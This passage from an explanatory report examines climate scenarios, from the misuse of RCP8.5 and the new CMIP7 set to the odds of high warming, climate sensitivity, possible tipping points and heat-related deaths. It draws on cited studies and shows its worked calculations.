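On a temperature chart, the band around a curve usually shows how much climate models disagree about a single scenario. The band around RCP8.5 shows the range of warming that models project if concentrations follow that pathway. It doesn't account for other pathways, so a reader who takes it as the range of possible futures has assumed that RCP8.5 will come true.

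People also quote only the top of the projected range. Cockerill wrote in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (5 June 2026) that under RCP8.5 temperatures could rise "by as much as 4.8 °C from pre-industrial levels". The figure appears to be the top of the IPCC's 2013 range, which was measured from 1986–2005. Measured from the late nineteenth century, the range is 3.2 to 5.4 °C, with a central projection of 4.3 °C. So 4.8 °C is 0.5 °C too high as the expected warming and 0.6 °C too low as the top of the range. Warming under RCP8.5 could also exceed 5.4 °C, because the IPCC gave this only as a "likely" range.

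The meaning of the shading will soon change again, because many of the new models will calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions instead of starting from fixed ones. Their bands will therefore include uncertainty about natural carbon sinks. If this makes the bands on future charts wider, it won't mean that scientists have become less certain about the climate.

### Scenarios credited to the IPCC

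Many descriptions of RCP8.5 attribute it to the IPCC. TABLE, a research digest, called it "a climate scenario developed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". In May 2026, Fox News referred to the panel's worst-case scenario, and a science magazine used the headline *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*.

The IPCC did not build the RCPs or their replacements, but attributing them to the panel is an understandable mistake because its reports made the RCPs famous. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the IPCC's comments on the new set carried no more weight than any other reviewer's.

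Modellers routinely choose new inputs for their next round of simulations. Wrongly attributing the scenario's retirement to the IPCC makes it look as if the IPCC had withdrawn a prediction and admitted a serious error. The Australian newspaper encouraged that reading when it wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts".

### Political uses of the retirement

President Trump made the same claim on 16 May 2026, writing on Truth Social that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief points out in a factcheck that the IPCC had not admitted this, that it doesn't own the scenarios, and that scenarios are not predictions.

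No one has shown that the projections were wrong. Current models still project more than 4 °C of warming by 2100 if emissions follow RCP8.5, but judgements about how likely those emissions are have changed.

The White House had made a more careful criticism a year earlier, in its May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order lists RCP8.5 among examples of the previous administration's misleading use of science. It describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on "highly unlikely assumptions", including coal use greater than recoverable reserves, and cites scientists' warnings against presenting it as a likely outcome. Much of this is fair. The National Climate Assessment did use RCP8.5 as its reference case. But the order also criticises agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use.

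The order followed a longer campaign. Project 2025, a set of policy proposals from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5, on the first day of a new administration. Hot Air's *The Great Climate Science Swindle Goes On* (2025) called RCP8.5 central to a "great turn-of-the-millennium climate science fraud" and cited Pielke in support.

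In testimony to the US Senate in June 2023, Pielke (2023) said that human-caused climate change is real and poses significant risks. Pielke and Ritchie attribute the misuse of scenarios to confusing names, the shortage of baselines, and the way the IPCC helped to organise research that it was supposed to assess, rather than to a conspiracy. Pielke adds that striking results attract journals and reporters. The history of the label fits this explanation much better than fraud, because the scenario's developers published its assumptions from the start, and several later objected publicly to how others were using it.

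The president's post and the "business as usual" captions both mistakenly treat RCP8.5 as a forecast. Researchers and journalists who used those captions made the post easier to believe.

### A corrected caption, and the names of the 2026 scenarios

Suppose that a chart of global temperature shows two shaded curves with this caption, which uses the same labels as the 2016 fisheries study:

> Global warming under business as usual (RCP8.5) and strong mitigation (RCP2.6). Source: IPCC forecast.

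A correct version would be longer:

> The chart shows projected warming above the 1850–1900 average if greenhouse gas concentrations follow a very high pathway (RCP8.5) or a low one (RCP2.6). The central projections for 2081–2100 are 4.3 °C (likely range 3.2–5.4 °C) and 1.6 °C (0.9–2.3 °C), respectively. The shading shows differences between climate models, not the range of possible emissions. Neither pathway is a forecast, and the gap between them is not the effect of climate policy alone. The number in each pathway's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, in W/m². The pathways come from IIASA and PBL, and the projections come from CMIP5 models, as assessed by the IPCC in 2013.

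Where there is room for only one line, "Warming if emissions are very high or low; neither is a forecast" avoids the worst mistakes.

The 2026 scenarios have names such as High, Medium and Low, which should make captions easier to write because they contain no number that readers could mistake for degrees. The set also no longer includes no-policy baselines, so the top scenario is no longer the obvious choice for "business as usual".

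The name "Medium" can also mislead, because it suggests a best estimate. The scenario continues the policies of 2025, and its designers say that nobody should consider it the most likely. It is not in the middle of the new set either. Its 2.9 °C of warming in 2100 is the second highest of the seven scenarios, slightly above High-to-low, in which emissions stay high until mid-century and then fall to net zero.

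Even with the new names, the gap between High and Very-low still reflects more than the difference between climate action and inaction. Each of the seven scenarios comes from a different integrated assessment model, and High assumes a world of rival countries while Very-low assumes a cooperative and sustainable one.

The meaning of "high" has also changed. Researchers and journalists have called RCP8.5 a high-emissions scenario for years, and older studies that use it will stay in circulation. A flood map for 2100 labelled "high emissions" could be based on RCP8.5 or on the new High scenario, which projects 1.6 °C less warming. Readers will be able to tell which only if the caption names the generation of scenarios.

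## How much warming is expected now, and how much more is possible

If governments keep their current policies unchanged, the world will probably be 2.5 to 3 °C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century. Meeting every pledge, including net-zero targets, would limit warming to about 2 °C. These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly than they assume. Under current policies, the chance of passing 4 °C is a few per cent by 2100 and rises after that if emissions continue.

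### Current policies and pledges

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' promises with their policies in a report each autumn. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the October 2026 report's projections for 2100 as 2.8 °C of warming under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, adds that warming would stay below 2.1 °C if countries also met their net-zero targets. The other widely quoted figures come from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November.

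| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current policies continue | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C (2.2–3.4) |
| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C (2.1–3.2) |
| They also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1 °C (1.7–2.6) |
| They meet every announced target, including net zero | 2.1 °C | 1.9 °C (1.5–2.4) |

The two columns contain similar figures but measure different things. UNEP's 2.8 °C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below (Jendrischik, 2026, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*). Climate Action Tracker's 2.7 °C is a median, so warming is equally likely to be above or below it. UNEP also gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4 °C. If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, UNEP's two figures imply a median of about 2.5 °C. That is about 0.4 °C below the 2.9 °C median of Medium, the CMIP7 scenario for current policies, while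 UNEP's headline figure is only 0.1 °C below it.

Part of that gap probably comes from assumptions about what happens after 2030, when most current policies run out. Modellers have several methods for extending policies beyond that date, and Van Vuuren and colleagues chose a strict one for Medium, in which existing policies stay in place and governments never add new ones. A projection that assumes countries keep up their past rate of effort will be lower. Medium's emissions also come from a single integrated assessment model, and another model might produce different emissions from the same policies.

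Some of the year-to-year change in these figures comes from revised methods and data rather than from policy. UNEP's current-policy figure fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but IIASA's *new climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* attributes 0.1 °C of that to changes in method. The figure for pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025 to 2.6 °C in 2026. Rogelj says the outlook has worsened mainly because the United States is dismantling its climate policies. Climate Action Tracker's current-policy figure also rose, from 2.6 to 2.7 °C, but mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections. UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they worked independently.

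Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, too close to the 2024 total to tell whether they rose or fell. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, but the Paris Agreement's targets require emissions to fall. Even in UNEP's lowest remaining pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century. That pathway requires a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

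### The seven CMIP7 scenarios

The CMIP7 scenarios cover a wider range of futures than the policy trackers do. The table gives Hausfather's estimates of warming in 2100 above the 1850–1900 average, with the 5–95% range in brackets. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, minus what people remove from the air.

| Scenario | What happens | Emissions in 2100 | Total, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 |
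| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Governments repeal climate policies | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then steep cuts | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | −9 | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
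| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then very large removals | −25 | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very-low | The fastest cuts considered plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

Figures from the spring of 2026 differ slightly from the September figures in the table, which use the final emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues had to publish their design before the integrated assessment models had finished, so they drew illustrative emissions curves and used them to estimate warming of about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. The 2.8 °C that Hausfather and others quoted for Medium in May also came from illustrative pathways. The September figures still come from the simple climate model FaIR, and the full Earth system models may give different results.

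Warming rises almost in proportion to total CO2 emissions. Emissions in the High scenario are 3,510 billion tonnes greater than in the Very-low scenario, and warming is 1.7 °C greater, or about 0.5 °C per thousand billion tonnes. This ratio includes the effect of other gases, which differ between the scenarios, but it is accurate enough for rough estimates.

### How an unlucky climate can outweigh lower emissions

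The same emissions can lead to very different amounts of warming. The range for the Medium scenario is 2.2 to 3.9 °C, entirely because of uncertainty about how the planet will respond. That range is as wide as the 1.7 °C difference between the lowest and highest medians in the table, 1.6 and 3.3 °C, which comes from people's choices.

Much of that uncertainty is about climate sensitivity. The energy balance from earlier, N = F − λT, gives a rough idea of the effect. The surplus N grows as the world warms. It is now about 1.12 W/m2 at roughly 1.4 °C of warming, or 0.8 W/m2 per degree. Replacing N with 0.8 × T and rearranging gives:

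T = F / (λ + 0.8)

At a sensitivity of 3 °C, λ is 1.3 and the denominator is 2.1. At 4.5 °C, λ falls to 0.87 and the denominator to 1.67. The same forcing then produces about 1.26 times as much warming (2.1 / 1.67), which raises the warming under Medium from 2.9 °C to roughly 3.7 °C.

That equals Hausfather's median for SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous generation, which emits about 2,300 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than Medium by 2100. Higher climate sensitivity than expected could therefore add as much warming as 60 years of fossil fuel emissions at today's rate. This calculation is crude, because if the climate were that sensitive, the planet should already have warmed more than it has, unless air pollution has offset more warming than scientists think. The FaIR range accounts for this by including only versions of the model that reproduce past temperatures,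 and its upper end for Medium is still 3.9 °C.

The carbon cycle is a separate source of uncertainty because it determines how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. Warmer water holds less of the gas, and warmer soils release more of it. Land and oceans also absorb a smaller share when emissions are high. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected that they would take up 70% of all carbon dioxide emitted by 2100 in its lowest scenario, but only 38% in SSP5-8.5.

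Thawing permafrost is the best-known of these feedbacks. The same IPCC report estimated that it would release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of global warming, with a range of roughly 11 to 150 billion. At Medium's 2.9 °C of warming, that is about 190 billion tonnes, or 435 billion at the top of the range. By the rule of thumb above, this adds around 0.1 °C, or 0.2 °C in the worse case. Methane from the same soils would add somewhat more. Permafrost makes every target harder to meet, but on these estimates it can't raise this century's warming from 3 °C to 5 °C.

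FaIR calculates concentrations from emissions, so its ranges include a simplified version of carbon-cycle uncertainty. Most of the new Earth system simulations will represent that uncertainty in more detail for carbon dioxide. But Van Vuuren and colleagues set the concentrations of methane and nitrous oxide in advance, so the main simulations will leave out any extra methane that wetlands release as they warm.

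### The chances of passing 3, 4 and 5 °C

Hausfather counted how many versions of FaIR passed each level of warming. The figures below come from that count or from Hausfather's other writing in September 2026. Figures in italics are interpolated from the published ranges and odds, assuming that warming follows a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the hot side.

| Scenario and date | More than 3 °C | More than 4 °C | More than 5 °C |
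| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, by 2100 | about 50% | 3% | *well under 1%* |
| Medium, by 2150 | about 75% | 25% | *about 4%* |
| High, by 2100 | *about 70%* | *about 14%* | *about 1%* |
| High, by 2150 | *about 95%* | 60–70% | 20–30% |

Hausfather gives two sets of odds for the High scenario in 2150. The lower set uses a 20-year average, which may explain some of the difference because the average passes a threshold later than single years do.

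The same interpolation gives about a one in four chance of passing 3 °C by 2100 under UNEP's current-policy projection, half of what Hausfather finds for Medium, because UNEP's median is lower. For 4 °C the two estimates are close, at 2% and 3%. Current policies therefore appear to carry a risk of a few per cent of 4 °C this century, while the chance of 3 °C depends heavily on the projection.

Every figure in the table assumes that the world follows the scenario. An overall probability would also need a probability for each scenario, which the designers declined to give. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that High has a 10% chance, Medium 50% and the lower scenarios 40%, and that the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 in the lower ones averages 0.5%:

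0.10 × 14% + 0.50 × 3% + 0.40 × 0.5% ≈ 3%

About half of this risk comes from the Medium scenario, so ruling out very high emissions would not rule out very high warming. The total is also sensitive to the probability assigned to each scenario. Doubling the probability of the High scenario to 20%, and taking the extra 10 percentage points from Medium, raises the total to about 4%.

### The dispute over 2150

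On 22 September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells argued in a *New York Times* opinion piece that the warming once described as a worst case "remains very much on the table". They put the chance of 3 °C under today's policies at about 50% by 2100 and 75% by 2150, and the chance of more than 4 °C by 2150 at 25%. Pielke (2026) replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* that they were bringing RCP8.5 back under another name.

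Pielke's main objection is to the dates. Integrated assessment models produced the emissions up to 2100, but the extensions to 2500 follow simple rules. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe the extensions as "decoupled" from the models, because nobody can usefully project population and technology that far ahead. In their High scenario, emissions level off by 2120, stay constant until 2180 and then fall to zero over a century. In the Medium scenario, emissions start to fall after 2100 and reach zero by 2250. Pielke argues that these extensions were meant for studying slow processes in the Earth system and provide no basis for a forecast.

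Pielke also found that total emissions under High by 2150 are nearly the same as under RCP8.5 by 2100. A rough calculation supports this. Emissions under High total 3,820 billion tonnes by 2100, and another 50 years at 55 billion tonnes a year would bring the total to about 6,600 billion. RCP8.5 has roughly 7,300 billion tonnes of emissions over the whole century. The world had already emitted around 900 billion of those by 2024, which leaves about 6,400 billion for the years after 2024.

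Pielke has a good case about the wording of the opinion piece. It refers to warming of 4 to 5 °C "this century" but supports this with the 25% chance for 2150. In the same scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C this century is 3%. The piece also describes the results as forecasts by the climate science community, but they are Hausfather's runs of a simple model under assumed emissions.

But Pielke makes a similar mistake when he says the authors gave 3 °C a 75% likelihood this century. They gave that figure for 2150, and their even odds for 2100 don't depend on the extensions at all. It would also be odd to ignore the years after 2100, because Medium still emits 34 billion tonnes a year then, and warming stops only once carbon dioxide emissions reach roughly zero. Pielke reports that Medium's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes by 2150, which by the earlier rule of thumb means another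 0.6 °C or so. To avoid most of that warming, emissions would have to collapse as soon as the century ended. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask every modelling group to run the scenarios to at least 2150, noting that the period up to 2100 gets shorter with each generation of scenarios. Hausfather points out that people born in the coming decades may live through the warming of those later years.

The 2150 odds are best read as projections that assume emissions decline slowly or not at all for another 50 years, rather than as forecasts. The year 2150 is about as far away now as 2026 was in 1900, when someone would have had little chance of predicting today's energy system.

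Warming is also slower under High than under RCP8.5, even where the two end at a similar temperature. In Hausfather's runs, the world warms from today's 1.4 °C by another 3.5 °C before 2100 under RCP8.5, and by 1.9 °C under High. High in 2150 is still a serious risk, but it differs from RCP8.5 in 2100 because society would have two more generations to move cities, breed crops and cut emissions before reaching 4 or 5 °C.

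### Whether the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC thinks

All of these odds depend on the values FaIR uses for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which have a median of 3 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 5.1 °C. If the true value is near the top of that range, the high warming that now looks unlikely becomes the central estimate.

James Hansen, the former NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to the US Senate made global warming front-page news, thinks it is. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), Hansen and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.8 °C, plus or minus 1.2 °C, largely from the last ice age. By their reckoning, the world was then about 7 °C colder than in the pre-industrial period. Thinner greenhouse gases and bright ice sheets had reduced the forcing by roughly 6 W/m2. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide gives:

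7 / 6 × 3.9 ≈ 4.6 °C

The result depends heavily on how cold the ice age was. The IPCC estimates the cooling at 5 to 7 °C, and 5 °C would give a sensitivity of only about 3.3 °C.

A second objection is that ice-age cooling is an imperfect guide to future warming. Cooper and colleagues, in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), found that the northern ice sheets cooled the oceans in a pattern that amplified the temperature change more than carbon dioxide does. After correcting for this and combining the result with other evidence, they estimated a climate sensitivity of 2.9 °C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. The objection is strong because it explains why even a very cold ice age needn't imply a very sensitive climate today.

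Hansen and colleagues put climate sensitivity at about 4.5 °C in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025). They think aerosols have masked more warming than the IPCC assumes. If so, the net forcing so far has been smaller, and the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it has. Their main evidence comes from the period after 2020, when new rules cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. They estimate that this added 0.5 W/m2 of forcing. Forster and colleagues put the effect of all sulphur reductions since 2020 at only around 0.1 W/m2, and most other estimates for shipping are also far below Hansen's.

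Michael Mann called the 2023 paper unconvincing, partly because the surface was warming about as fast as models had projected. That objection is weaker now because the warming trend has clearly sped up. But faster warming doesn't require high climate sensitivity, since rising greenhouse gases and cleaner air would speed it up at ordinary sensitivity too, and a few very hot years can reflect natural variation.

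Satellite data give Hansen some support. The planet's energy surplus has roughly doubled since the early 2000s, as the Earth has reflected less sunlight. Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this trend, which makes values near 2 °C harder to believe. Models with a sensitivity of 3 to 4 °C can come close to the observed trend, so the finding doesn't single out 4.5 °C.

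The best estimate of climate sensitivity is still about 3 °C. Hansen's estimate of 4.5 °C is a minority position with some evidence behind it. FaIR's range includes 4.5 °C, so the odds in the table already allow for the possibility that Hansen is right. If he is, the Medium scenario would warm the world by roughly 3.7 °C by 2100.

The 2023 paper is also the source of the claim that 10 °C of warming is already "in the pipeline". That is how much the Earth would eventually warm if today's greenhouse gas forcing persisted for thousands of years, long enough for ice sheets to melt and expose the darker surface beneath. Hansen and colleagues lower the estimate to 8 °C if today's aerosols also persist. Neither figure is a projection for this century, and neither amount of warming is inevitable.

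### The break-up of low clouds

Standard climate models might also miss a sudden change that gradual feedbacks can't produce. One possible change involves stratocumulus clouds, which form low, flat sheets over about a fifth of the subtropical and tropical oceans and reflect much of the sunlight that hits them. These sheets persist because their tops radiate heat upwards and cool. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, which carries moisture up from the sea and replenishes the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead would make the cloud tops cool less efficiently and weaken the stirring.

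In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming*, Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) simulated a patch of stratocumulus cloud a few kilometres across in fine detail. When carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 ppm, the cloud sheet broke into scattered clouds, and the extra sunlight warmed the world by about 8 °C, on top of the greenhouse warming that had caused the break-up. The sheet re-formed only after carbon dioxide dropped far below 1,200 ppm, so the change would be hard to undo.

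A concentration of 1,200 ppm corresponds to a forcing of about 7.8 W/m2. RCP8.5 passes that level shortly before 2100 if other greenhouse gases are included as carbon dioxide equivalent, but carbon dioxide alone would not pass it until the next century. The High scenario stays below the 1,200 ppm threshold this century, since its 3.3 °C of warming implies a forcing of roughly 6 to 7 W/m2, or about 860 to 1,040 ppm.

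Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming in the extension of High to settle at around 6 °C. With λ at 1.3, holding the world at 6 °C takes a forcing of 1.3 × 6, or 7.8 W/m2, which is almost exactly the threshold for losing these clouds. A world that followed High into the 23rd century could therefore be at risk of losing them, and FaIR's projections don't include that possibility.

It is unclear how seriously to take this result. Schneider and colleagues used one small patch to represent all the world's stratocumulus, and they represented the surrounding atmosphere and ocean very simply. The threshold rose when they let the large-scale sinking of air over the clouds weaken with warming, as many models project. The result is hard to check with global models, because their grid cells are far bigger than the eddies that sustain the clouds. The mechanism is physically sound, but 1,200 ppm is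 a first estimate from one idealised set-up. The early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, provides some support. The world was then more than 10 °C warmer than before industrialisation, which has been difficult to reproduce in many models, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that a loss of these clouds might help to explain the warmth.

### A runaway greenhouse

The most extreme proposal is that the Earth could become like Venus. Normally a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which limits the warming. But warming also puts more water vapour in the air, and water vapour traps heat. Once the air is humid enough, the planet can't emit more than about 280 W/m2, however hot the surface becomes. If it absorbs more sunlight than that, the surface keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated.

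The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m2 of sunlight, well below the limit. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that carbon dioxide could conceivably trigger a runaway, but only at around 100 times today's concentration, or some 40,000 ppm. Ramirez and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2014 with a more consistent method and found that no amount of carbon dioxide would trigger one on the present Earth. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably push the planet over the limit in a billion years or more.

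Burning fossil fuels would leave the carbon dioxide concentration far below the lower of these two thresholds. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that burning all proved and probable reserves would release 8,032 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the atmospheric concentration by 1 ppm, so even if oceans and plants absorbed none of it, the concentration would rise by about 1,030 ppm, to roughly 1,460 ppm. That would pass the proposed threshold for low clouds, but it is less than 4% of the concentration in Goldblatt's calculation.

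## What high warming would do to health, food and coasts

On current evidence, none of the direct physical effects of 4 °C of warming would kill a quarter of humanity. Heat would probably kill several million people a year, most of them old or living in poor, hot countries. Rising seas could drive tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes, but slowly enough for most to move away in time. Crop losses are the most dangerous of the three, because a world food shortage would affect people who never experience extreme heat or a flood. Few researchers have studied warming above 4 °C, so there is little evidence about its effects.

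### The limits of human heat tolerance

Humidity makes heatwaves more dangerous because people cool themselves mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity. It is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which evaporation cools much as it cools sweating skin. At 46 °C and 10% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 22 °C. At 32 °C and 90% humidity, it is nearly 31 °C, which is harder for the body to cope with.

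Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that nobody can survive for long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core is about 37 °C, and the skin has to stay at 35 °C or below for heat to flow outwards. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweat stops removing heat, so even a fit person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat. Sherwood and Huber calculated that such conditions would begin to occur at about 7 °C of global warming, and that at 11–12 °C they would affect the places where most people now live.

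Later work lowered the first of those figures. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, newer climate models project wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C in the Persian Gulf and South Asia at 3 to 4 °C of warming, though not every year. Weather stations in Jacobabad in Pakistan and Ras al-Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates have already recorded such temperatures for short periods.

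The limit was also too high. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, used laboratory measurements of young, healthy people doing very light activity. In humid air, the volunteers' core temperature kept rising once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 30.6 °C. In hot, dry air, this happened at an even lower wet-bulb temperature. Physiologists call such heat "uncompensable", and around six hours of it can cause serious illness or death.

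The exact limit is uncertain. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a US Army model of the body to estimate the limit for minimal activity in humid conditions at 34 °C and 95% humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 33 °C. They counted conditions as livable if core body temperature stayed below about 38 °C for six hours, which may explain part of the difference.

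A few degrees of warming change the projections greatly. The table gives estimates by Vecellio and colleagues of the total time per year that the projected population of 2050 would spend above each limit. The last column divides that total by roughly 9.2 billion people.

| Global warming | Above 35 °C wet-bulb (billion person-hours) | Above the measured limit (billion person-hours) | Average per person |
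| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 °C | 0.02 | 86 | 9 hours |
| 3 °C | 0.8 | 350 | 38 hours |
| 4 °C | 5.6 | 1,080 | 117 hours |

At 4 °C, about 2.7 billion people would face the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above the measured limit every year. For 364 million of them it would be three months or more. The hours per year in individual cities vary widely:

| City | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
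| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 340 | 1,276 | 2,407 |
| Lahore, Pakistan | 147 | 447 | 1,014 |
| Delhi, India | 39 | 171 | 557 |
| Shanghai, China | 19 | 101 | 328 |
| Lagos, Nigeria | 1 | 12 | 109 |
| Chicago, US | 1 | 6 | 32 |

These figures are calculated as if everyone tolerated heat as well as young adults. Stanford University's *Study maps extreme heat risks for older adults* (2026) reports that Qinqin Kong, Eran Bendavid and colleagues found two to eight times as many people exposed when they used separate limits for older people. Each extra degree of warming exposes roughly a billion more people to at least 180 hours of uncompensable heat a year. At 3 °C, 1.5 billion of the people exposed would be in India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh, nearly three-quarters of the world total.

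Stanford University also reports that old people face more of this heat at 1.5 °C of warming than young adults do at 4 °C, which is true of the proportion affected but not the number. Gizmodo's *Extreme Heat May Be Even More Dangerous to Older Adults* gives figures of 22% of people over 60 (290 million) at 1.5 °C and 17.4% of young adults (490 million) at 4 °C.

### Why exposure is a poor guide to deaths

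Matthews, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality impacts of the most extreme heat events*, found that 2.2% of the world's land had at least one hour of uncompensable heat for young adults between 1994 and 2023. They expect this share to reach about 6.7% at 2 °C of warming and about 40% at 4 to 5 °C. For older adults, the share is 20.9% now, and they expect 35% at 2 °C and more than 60% at 4 to 5 °C. A single hour over the limit doesn't make a place uninhabitable. If it did, a fifth of the world's land would already be uninhabitable for older people.

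Matthews and colleagues also mapped a higher threshold, at which six hours of exposure would raise core temperature to an almost certainly lethal 42 °C. Conditions on nearly 2% of land have already crossed it for older adults, mostly in North Africa, around the Persian Gulf and on the plains of northern India and Pakistan. Yet those regions have reported few mass deaths from heat. The review gives three possible reasons: health records may be poor, people in hot places may tolerate more heat than the North American volunteers did, and they may know how to avoid the heat.

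Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) describes a study of six past heatwaves by Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which suggests how much staying out of the sun matters. All six heatwaves included periods when six hours in full sun would have killed people over 65. Only those in Larkana, Pakistan, and Phoenix, Arizona, had periods that older people could not have survived even in the shade. Arizona State University's interview *It’s time to prepare for deadlier heat waves* (2026) adds that air conditioning helps further where people have it. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues think that many heat deaths go unreported, particularly in developing countries.

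The death toll will therefore depend in large part on access to cooling. In the Stanford projections, everyone in Qatar and Bahrain faces repeated uncompensable heat at 3 °C of warming, but both countries are rich and already have widespread air conditioning. People in Al Hudaydah probably have much less access to cooling, because Yemen has been at war for more than a decade.

Air conditioning also makes cities dependent on electricity. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone and colleagues (2023) simulated a multi-day blackout in Phoenix during a severe heatwave. About 13,000 people died in the simulation, a little under 1% of the city's population. This would be among the worst disasters in American history, but even if it happened in every hot city at once, the death toll would be far below a quarter of humanity. A collapse that cut off power for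 years would be much worse, but something other than heat would have started it.

### How many people heat would kill

Most heat deaths so far have not involved uncompensable heat. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. Heat strains the heart, lungs and kidneys, and mostly kills people who are already frail. It caused about 546,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, according to Lancet Countdown figures cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Extreme Heat*. The October 2026 edition of the Lancet Countdown found that heat deaths were rising faster than a decade ago, according to WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026).

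The most thorough projection comes from *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020). It combines death records from about 40 countries with local temperatures to estimate how many more people die on very hot and very cold days, and how far higher incomes and long experience of heat reduce those deaths. People in Houston, for example, cope with a hot day better than people in Seattle do.

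The results below are for 2100 under RCP8.5, which in this study means about 4.5 °C of warming. They are net of the lives saved by milder winters. The last column applies each rate to today's population.

| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year | Deaths a year among 8.3 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No income growth and no adaptation | 221 | 18 million |
| Income growth only | 104 | 8.6 million |
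| Income growth and adaptation | 73 | 6.1 million |

The study assumed the social storyline SSP3, in which the population reaches about 12.6 billion. At that size, the bottom row's 73 deaths per 100,000 people would mean roughly 9 million deaths a year. The rate is very uncertain, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 6 to 101 per 100,000.

At 2.4 °C of warming, close to what countries' pledges would deliver, the burden is 84% smaller, at the equivalent of about 14 deaths per 100,000 instead of 85. Both figures include the cost of adaptation as well as deaths.

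The projected effect on death rates varies widely between countries. Carleton and colleagues project 107 extra deaths per 100,000 people in today's low-income countries by the end of the century under RCP8.5, and 25 fewer in high-income ones, where cold kills more people than heat does. The gap should be visible well before then. Eco-Business' *Heat inequality* reports a projected 51 extra deaths per 100,000 in Pakistan by 2050, about the same as the country's current death rate from strokes.

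The economist Daniel Bressler reached a similar total using a different method. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, he projects 4.6 million excess deaths a year by 2100, and 83 million in total by then, in a scenario where warming reaches roughly 4 °C. Limiting warming to 2.4 °C would avoid 74 million of those deaths.

The worst case in the table, 18 million deaths a year, is about 0.2% of humanity. Thirty years at that rate would bring deaths equal to 6.6% of today's population, which is below the 10% threshold for global decimation. Most of the dead would be old.

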